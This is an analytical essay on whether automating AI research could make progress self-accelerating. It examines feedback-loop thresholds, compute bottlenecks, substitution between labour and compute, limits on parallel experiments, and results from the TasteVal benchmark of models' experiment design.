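Cunningham and colleagues have usable estimates for two of the three terms. They set *r* to 1, because efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have all roughly tripled each year. They leave out the compute that runs AI agents because they lack data on it. They set *c* to 6.5, which is how strongly ECI scores rise with training compute. This assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent amount of extra compute.

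The paper has almost no evidence for the value of ε, so it calculates how large ε would have to be for the feedback to sustain itself. Since 1 × ε × 6.5 exceeds 1 when ε is above about 0.15, each ECI point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have had to raise research productivity at Anthropic by about 15%.

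Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was not clear that AI made engineers any faster. If uplift has since reached the factor of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, the gain in log uplift is (ln 4)/16, or about 0.09 per point. Uplift would have needed to reach about 12 over the same 16 points to meet the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for two lower estimates of uplift.

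| | Uplift after 16 points | Gain per point (ε) | *r* × ε × *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's best guess | 1.55 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Kwa's estimate for coding agents | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Needed for the threshold | 11.7 | 0.15 | 1 |

Even if the staff's answer was accurate, 0.56 is probably too high. Uplift refers to people's work, but research effort also includes experimental compute, which AI doesn't multiply in the same way. If people account for half of research effort, a fourfold uplift only doubles the total, and the gain falls to 0.04 per point. The calculation also combines figures for two different models, since the poll asked about Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

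But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think ε is probably increasing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose uplift reached only 1.2 after the first 8 points and 4 after all 16. The average over all 16 is still 0.09 per point, but the average over the last 8 is ln(4/1.2)/8 = 0.15, almost exactly the threshold.

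Anthropic's later polls are also too informal to settle which side of the threshold the company is on. Users of its best internal model reported a twelvefold gain, but that model presumably scores well over 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the difference were 25 points, the average would be 0.10 per point, still too low. However, the reported gain had also doubled since Claude Mythos 5, and a doubling exceeds the threshold if the newer model is less than 4.5 points better.

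Another way to estimate ε is from laboratories' budgets. Cunningham and colleagues cite research implying that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the existing model. If a laboratory spends a tenth of its R&D budget on running agents, and divides its budget sensibly, a point adds only 1.5% to 3% to its research effort. For a point to add 15%, the laboratory would have to spend at least half its budget on agents. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the underlying study dates from 2023, before coding agents were widely used. But the method gives a reason to track the share of their budgets that laboratories spend on agents. OpenAI's figures suggest this share is rising quickly.

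### Changing the growth rates

The return to research depends on two growth rates that are hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, but also cite estimates of 2.5-fold to 10-fold at frontier scale. The next table applies their formula to other growth rates, which they don't do. The last column assumes a gain of (ln 4)/16 per point, as in the staff poll.

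| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | Return to research (*r*) | Threshold for ε | *r* × ε × *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 3x | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 3x | 3x | 1 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 3.5x | 3x | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 10x | 3x | 2.10 | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| 10x | 6x | 1.29 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 10x | 10x | 1 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 0.07 and the loop sustains itself. If efficiency grows tenfold but research effort grows sixfold, perhaps because the laboratory runs many more agents, the threshold rises to 0.12 and the loop again fails to sustain itself.

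The tenfold case fits poorly with the rest of the calibration because, with *c* at 6.5, it would account for the whole rise in the ECI and leave no part of it to growth in training compute. If the tenfold estimate includes improvements that the ECI misses, *c* should be lower than 6.5, and the threshold would be higher than 0.07. Concluding that the loop already sustains itself requires accepting the tenfold estimate, a *c* of 6.5 and the staff's fourfold uplift, and it seems unlikely that all three are right.

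Research effort is difficult to measure even in fields with good records. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) give the example of chess programs, where researchers could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone working on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow count can grow much faster, which makes the return to research effort look lower. They also warn against leaving out inputs such as experimental compute. If efficiency triples in a year when the number of researchers grows by half and experimental compute triples, counting only researchers gives a return of 2.7, while weighting researchers and compute equally gives 1.5. In many cases, none of the measures they tried predicted progress significantly better than assuming that research effort had no effect.

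In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out economic feedback. More capable models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data, which make the next model more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops add to the algorithmic one. If the algorithmic loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops would need to supply the remaining 0.44 for the feedback to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate how strong the economic loops are, partly because they expect these loops to work more slowly.

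The calculation also leaves out what laboratories learn from one another. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold together even when none does so alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 of a further improvement at the same laboratory and 0.5 at the other. The 0.6 is below the threshold of 1, but the total across both laboratories is 1.1. Published papers, staff who change jobs and shared software could carry improvements between laboratories in this way, so figures from one company may understate the feedback in the whole industry.

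### If AI did all the research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a more favourable conclusion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI has already replaced human researchers and that the number of chips stays fixed. If models become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort therefore rises in proportion to efficiency, so ε × *c* equals 1 and acceleration sustains itself if *r*, the return to research, is above 1. With a fourfold uplift, today's ε × *c* is 0.56, so *r* would have to be above 1.8.

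They illustrate this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. A single AI researcher needs to write two papers to double efficiency, which takes two months, and there are then two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes three months, and if the one after that needs 18, the four AI researchers take four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If this continued forever, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months.

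Eth and Davidson base their estimate of the return mostly on work by Epoch AI. Epoch's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the range for AI to about 1 to 4 because these estimates omit some gains, including most new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress benefited from a growing supply of chips.

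These adjustments are judgements, and each could move the estimate by as much as a factor of two. Image recognition is the closest match to AI research among the five, and its measured return is not reliably above 1 even before adjustment. Epoch AI also measured effort by the number of researchers, which probably overstates the return if experimental compute grew faster than that number. The final range of 0.5 to 2 makes self-sustaining acceleration plausible after full automation but gives no strong reason to expect it.

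A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still bring a year of very fast progress. If the first doubling takes a month and the return is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software would become about 30 times better in just under a year. According to the paper, this might be similar to the present yearly gain from software and chips combined, but it would come from software alone, at a time when AI could already do all AI research.

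### Narrow gains and growth spurts

The condition applies only to the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. The feedback loop can sustain itself through these even if the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy improve no faster than before.

Suppose efficiency grows threefold in one year, sixfold in the next and twelvefold in the third. If narrow capabilities always gain 6.5 points per unit of log efficiency, they rise by 7, 12 and 16 points. If the rate for broad capabilities falls from 6.5 to 4 and then 2.5, they rise by 7, 7 and 6 points. The rate might fall like this if a model could learn to speed up training code from automated tests, but needed scarce data to learn to manage a project or treat a patient.

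The ECI might not show the difference, because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade. Narrow progress could also spread to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on benchmarks might find a way to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

Even narrow progress may come only in short bursts. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-part example, AI improves only one part of the training process. The overall effect depends on that part's share of the compute. The share is half at first, so a 1% improvement in the part saves about 0.5% of the total compute, and the feedback loop is half as strong as it would be if AI improved the whole process.

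As AI makes one part of the process more efficient, that part's share of the compute shrinks. Suppose a loop would have a strength of 3 if AI helped with both parts, but AI helps with only one, which starts out using half the compute. The loop's strength is then 1.5, enough to sustain acceleration. Once the improved part is twice as efficient, it uses only a third of the compute, and the loop's strength falls to 1. By then the whole process is only a third more efficient than at the start. After that, even the part that AI is improving stops accelerating.

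Some components also have little room to improve. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already use 50% of its computing power, research can at most double their efficiency. Burtsev expects a whole approach to AI to have a similar limit. A feedback loop can pass the threshold and amplify progress for a time, then fall back below the threshold as the approach runs out of improvements. A new approach might then start the loop again.

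### The time needed to go round the loop

Many models of self-improving AI use smooth equations in which any feedback above the threshold leads to infinite capability at some finite date. This implies that progress would become extraordinarily fast before some physical limit stopped it. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, a model has to help design a successor, which the company must then train before it can help design the next model. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*.

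If every trip around the feedback loop takes six months, only finitely many trips fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability, however large. Capability may grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite at a finite date. For that to happen, the time per trip has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time.

An old example that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the difference. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings by the end of year four. If no doubling can take less than three months, however, there are only five doublings by the end of year four, and computers are 32 times faster. After that,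 speed grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate no longer rises.

Ord finds a path like this quite plausible for AI. Progress would speed up while automation shortened the generation time, settle at a fast but steady rate once the generation time could fall no further, and then level off. If a measurement like that of Cunningham and colleagues gave a product above 1 today, it would mean that progress is accelerating now, but whether it ends in an explosion would still depend on how the loop behaves later. Ord therefore treats such a measurement as limited evidence and suggests that laboratories report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

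Eth and Davidson thought the time needed for training would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. By repeating this, it could keep shortening its training runs. Ord doubts that this can continue indefinitely. Some loops are very short, such as an agent rewriting the software that manages its own work, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

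Generation time matters even without an explosion. In Burtsev's model, a loop with a reproduction number of 1.2 can multiply the effect of a small improvement by at most 1.2 in each development cycle. However many researchers and chips the company adds, the effect takes almost two years to double with six-month cycles and about one year with three-month cycles.

Ord does not conclude that slower feedback would be safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, the acceleration would not sustain itself, but each year would bring as much progress as a decade did at the old pace.

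## Do compute and elapsed time limit faster research?

A laboratory can use AI agents to increase its research labour much faster than it can add chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. A tenfold increase in research labour may therefore mostly lengthen the queue for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this constraint among the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own development through software alone.

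A laboratory cannot quickly turn more money into more compute. Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so the company could presumably have afforded more chips. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and told investors that customers want more computing power than it has. A laboratory's compute is close to fixed over a few months but can grow substantially over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

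### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI put only a tenth of its 2024 R&D compute into final training runs. It started from reports of figures that OpenAI had shown to investors. These were $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research, for a total of $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of training the models that OpenAI released at about $500 million.

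The training cost is uncertain, but it was probably well under half of R&D compute. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, or just under a quarter of R&D compute. The 90% attributed to other R&D covers experiments, but also generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

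*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
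| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that follows the leaders can copy what worked for them, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a higher share of its compute on final training. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

Anthropic's accounts are less detailed. Epoch AI, citing press reports, says the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of that went to training, research and internal use. The filing doesn't separate spending on experiments, final training runs and the agents that write Anthropic's code. Those agents use compute too, which leaves less for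 the experiments they are meant to speed up.

AI companies also need chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for research. Epoch AI estimates that R&D took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but about half of its compute in 2025. If these shares applied to OpenAI's chips, a fourfold increase in total compute would have given its researchers about 2.7 times as much compute.

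### How easily labour replaces compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Demirer and colleagues used to describe how software moves from code to release, can also describe how easily research labour replaces compute. Let *K* be experimental compute and *L* research labour, both equal to 1 at the start. If they have equal weights, research output is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

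With ten times the labour and the same chips, output at σ = 2 (ρ = ½) is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3 times as high. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(*K* × *L*), and output is √10 = 3.2 times as high. At σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1), it is 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times as high. This last calculation is the same as Amdahl's law for a project in which half the work becomes ten times faster. At this σ, output cannot more than double, however much labour is added.

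| Labour, with compute fixed | Output at σ = 2 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.46x | 1.41x | 1.33x |
| 10x | 4.3x | 3.2x | 1.8x |
| 100x | 30x | 10x | 1.98x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2x |

Each input's share of research spending is a better guide to its weight than the equal weights used for convenience. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending, which leaves a third for labour. With these weights, ten times the labour gives 3.0 times the output at σ = 2, 2.2 times at σ = 1 and 1.4 times at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling on output falls to 1.5 times, though it rises whenever the laboratory gets more chips.

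σ also affects whether acceleration can sustain itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, take a laboratory where AI can fully replace human researchers and the number of chips stays fixed. If σ is above 1, compute eventually stops mattering and the condition is the one Eth and Davidson used, a return to research above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the laboratory has to multiply the return by labour's weight before comparing it with 1. With a weight of a third, the return would have to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill's growth figures for OpenAI imply a return of just under 1, which this correction reduces to about 0.3.

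If σ is below 1, even a high return isn't enough to keep progress accelerating, because the extra labour soon has too few experiments to work with. That would require ideas to become easier to find as technology advanced. But then a fixed team of people would also make ever faster progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A low σ still allows a temporary gain, such as the 1.8 in the table.

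### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from AI companies' spending. They used 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company buys more of it per employee, and the increase is larger if compute can easily replace labour. If the relative price falls to a tenth, σ is 1 if the company uses 10 times as much compute per employee and 2 if it uses 100 times as much.

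Their first version counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. With equal weights, ten times the labour would then produce 4.6 times the output. The second version counts near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's own models, because useful tests of new methods may have to grow as models grow. It gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour would not increase output without extra experiments.

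Both results reflect compute's growing share of what the companies spent on compute and staff. Raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, so by that measure the growing share means the companies were replacing staff with compute. But models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and by that measure the growing share means the companies probably couldn't do without compute.

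Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first is based on better data. But adding the size of the companies' training runs to the calculation reversed the answer, when it should have made no difference if raw compute were the right measure.

The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute equalled a third of its training compute every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In Epoch AI's breakdown, R&D compute outside final training runs is about nine times the compute for those runs. A wrong ratio would affect the estimates only if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input the second version is about, so that input never varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

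They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, which slightly overstates how well the first version held up. When they calculated compute prices differently, its σ fell to 0.89, although the margin of error includes 1. In their theory, output has a ceiling if σ is below 1, but at 0.89 with equal weights that ceiling is around 300 times the starting output. A laboratory would take a very long time to notice such a limit, whereas the near-zero values in the second version would matter almost at once.

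If labour can't replace compute, slower growth in compute means slower progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that growth in models' time horizons stays proportional to growth in compute. Under that assumption, if compute had been quadrupling each year and now only doubled, a horizon that used to double every seven months would double every fourteen. The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030. Its equation has no separate term for research labour, so it would underestimate progress if agents could make up for slower growth in compute.

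### Experiments on the research process

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that more statistics of this kind would do little to settle the dispute. Counts of a laboratory's staff and chips leave out ideas that come from elsewhere. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that came largely from work on image recognition. The economic models also fit poorly, because economists designed them for economies where research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas fully automated research could multiply its inputs many times within a few years.

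Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the algorithms. If groups with few chips did nearly as well as groups with many, compute would be a weak constraint. A second experiment would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in progressively larger ones. A third would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data, because they would think self-sustaining acceleration less likely if most past progress came from data.

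Only a few companies can afford the second kind at full scale. The first kind is also informative only if the differences it involves are large. If a trial doubled labour and kept compute fixed, the gain would be 46% with a σ of 2 and 33% with a σ of 0.5, and differences between individual researchers could easily hide that gap. With ten times the labour, the gains would be 4.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Few laboratories could have hired enough people for such a trial, but they could now run it with agents.

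### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips needs time, because researchers often can't plan one experiment until they have seen the result of another. For example, a researcher might have 1,023 learning rates (the size of the adjustments made to a model during training) to choose from and want the highest one at which training remains stable. Each test takes a day. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time rules out half of it, so the researcher needs ten tests, one after another. With more chips, the researcher can run several tests at once and narrow the range further each day.

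| Tests run at once | Days needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Halving the time takes only 50% more tests, but cutting it to one day takes about a hundred times as many, and adding more chips can't cut it below a day. Chips that ran each test ten times faster would also finish in a day, with only the original ten tests. An agent that plans the next test in a minute instead of an hour also shortens every round, though by less. A second agent of the same speed helps only if it has something useful to do at the same time.

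Most economic models treat this duplication as a constant discount. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), as in Jones's equation, the exponent λ represents how much parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times the effort makes progress ten times faster, and a million times the effort makes it a thousand times faster, with no upper limit. The paper leaves limits on experimental compute to later work.

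Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that a field could make use of unlimited research effort at any given time. He points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. How much effort a field can use depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's system for running teams of agents.

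What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Trammell believes a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and he still expects automated research to produce an explosion in technology.

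Agents should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything their predecessors knew, and they can share code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of the same model share its biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer directions than a much smaller group of people with different views.

He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. The results would show at what group size extra agents begin to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools increase that size. A laboratory could run this test cheaply, but training a small model takes little time, so the results would provide little evidence about research that requires waiting weeks for a large training run.

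### Getting more from the same chips

Extra labour can also make existing compute go further, for example through smaller experiments. If a model a thousandth of the usual size gives the same answer, the compute for one full-size test is enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version and find that a fixed saving does not change the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, since small tests grow along with the models they represent. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. The evidence that many gains appear only at large scale suggests this will be difficult.

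Laboratories could also keep their chips busier. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. They assume that even in the early stages of final training, chips do only 15% to 35% of the calculations they theoretically could. If a laboratory's experiments reached 10% of that theoretical maximum, and AI agents raised this to 20% by watching jobs overnight, the laboratory could run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Two more doublings would bring utilization to 80%, close to the physical limit.

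Faster code has a similar effect. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent, has already found improvements that cut language model training time by 1%. But a speed-up that applies equally to experiments and final training may not allow more near-frontier experiments, because the company can use the saved compute to train a larger model, which then needs larger experiments.

The remaining option is to choose experiments better. If a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month and only 10 affect what it does next, raising the 10 to 30 would help as much as tripling its compute. Researchers could spend more time on each design, have agents look for flaws before a run starts, and stop unpromising runs early. A compute multiplier for research taste measures this same saving. The saving could be large, but only if the agents have better judgement than the people who choose the experiments now. Running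 more copies of an agent with poor judgement would not achieve it.

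## How well do models design experiments on a given problem?

Jaffe and Sherburn built the TasteVal benchmark to compare how well models and experts choose experiments, without testing how well they write code. The benchmark divides the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder may not suggest ideas or interpret results, and if a description leaves out something important, it must reject the experiment instead of filling the gap.

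The benchmark covers experimental design and the interpretation of results, which *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, calls "tactical taste". It does not cover the choice of problem, and *rTaste* (2026), which measures early research judgement, describes the benchmark as a test of efficiency on a fixed task.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions can't end up in training data, but they published a similar, unused task. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and selects 500 million for training a small language model. All nine languages count equally towards the score, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, so the model would see the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher has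 to work out whether that much repetition helps and how strictly to filter the other languages.

Each attempt gets 40 hours of computation on one H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, spread over at most 120 hours. Only time when the GPU is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so a model can think between experiments without using them up. After each experiment the Researcher sees a score on one set of data, but the final result comes from another set that it never sees.

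Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts worked with the same Coder and the same budget as the models, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The test is fairly demanding because it compares a model's average over six runs with the best of about three people.

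### The compute multiplier

If a model needs 20 GPU hours to match a result that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model never matches the expert, Jaffe and Sherburn find when the expert first reached the model's final score. If that took the expert 10 GPU hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. They take the geometric mean over runs and then over tasks. If a model is far from the experts' level, they compare it with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result.

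A second measure, the performance multiplier, is a model's final score on a scale where a very simple solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1. It does not account for how long the model took. The table gives both measures for seven of the 20 models.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
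| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for all models barely changes its multiplier. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so the result depends heavily on which eight tasks are in the benchmark. An unusual task tends to move all the models' multipliers in the same direction, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single multiplier.

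The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant acceleration.

### Why efficiency rose faster than scores

From GPT-5 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose 19-fold, while the final score only a little more than doubled. The gap can be this large because scores rise more slowly as a run goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 5 hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.8 has a multiplier of 5/40, or 0.125. A model that finishes at 0.95 has a multiplier of 20/40, or 0.5, which is four times as high even though its score is only 19% higher.

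The same thing happens above the expert's level. A model that scores 1 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, but in the remaining 20 hours it may only reach 1.03. The compute multiplier is the right measure if a laboratory wants to match its experts' results with less compute, but the final score is more informative if it wants results its experts could not get. By final score, the best models are only 9% to 14% ahead.

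Part of the acceleration may also come from the shape of these curves. Weak models finish at scores that the expert passed early, while still improving quickly, so a better score adds little to their multiplier. Stronger models finish where the expert's curve is nearly flat, so a small gain in score adds a lot. Steady improvement in scores could therefore produce an accelerating multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 instead of the experts, but its curve presumably flattens too. When they recalculated the results as if the runs had ended earlier, the recent doubling time got longer, which fits this explanation. But the change was modest, and for any budget of at least 10 hours the doubling time stayed within the original interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

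### How the models work

Training involves chance, so the same recipe gives a slightly different score each time. If identical runs differ by 0.02, a gain of 0.01 may be luck, and a researcher who keeps every such gain will collect changes that do nothing. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which sets the random choices in training.

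Fable 5.1 also packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom gave up on an idea midway unless the code had a bug. Experts usually changed one thing at a time and cancelled about five experiments per run, compared with 0.6 for Fable 5.1. So a model can beat the experts on compute but be worse at deciding whether a result means anything, which is part of research taste.

Newer models make better use of a long run. Fable 5.1 still improved its solution after 30 GPU hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often found one workable solution and spent the rest of the run adjusting its settings.

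More thinking also seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. In these runs it often predicted numerical results before an experiment and listed conditions for stopping early. On six tasks, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one at its highest setting and cost 53% more, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no gain. If larger tests confirm the effect, a laboratory short of chips for experiments could use extra AI labour to get more from the chips it has.

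Separating the Researcher from the Coder does not seem to have hurt the models' performance. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the roles were separate, a difference well within the margin of error.

### No new inventions

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether the models had original ideas. They took 540 solutions that models had chosen as their final answers, 30 from each of 18 models, and had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort them into four classes. A *tuned* solution follows a known recipe with different settings. A *composed* one combines published methods, using each more or less as published. A *modified* one changes the structure of at least one method, and an *invented* one has at least one structural component not found in the literature.

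None of the 540 experiments was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 others from the most efficient tenth of runs, some of which failed. Modified solutions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, while composed solutions became the majority among runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5.

But the experts didn't invent any new methods either. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The result therefore doesn't show that models are less original than people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to develop a new method, or combining known methods may be the best way to score well on these tasks. Still, the recent doubling time describes progress at recombining and adapting known methods, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

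### Research without a clear score

In TasteVal, a model can check its score after every experiment, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. But researchers at a laboratory often have to decide for themselves what to measure. To see how models do without this feedback, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the model no longer saw the scoring rule, its scores or the data behind them. On these tasks the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

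With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts did the tasks with the scores visible, and hiding the scores would presumably have slowed the experts down too. The two drops were proportionally similar, so the experiment gives no reason to think taste is improving more slowly on messier problems.

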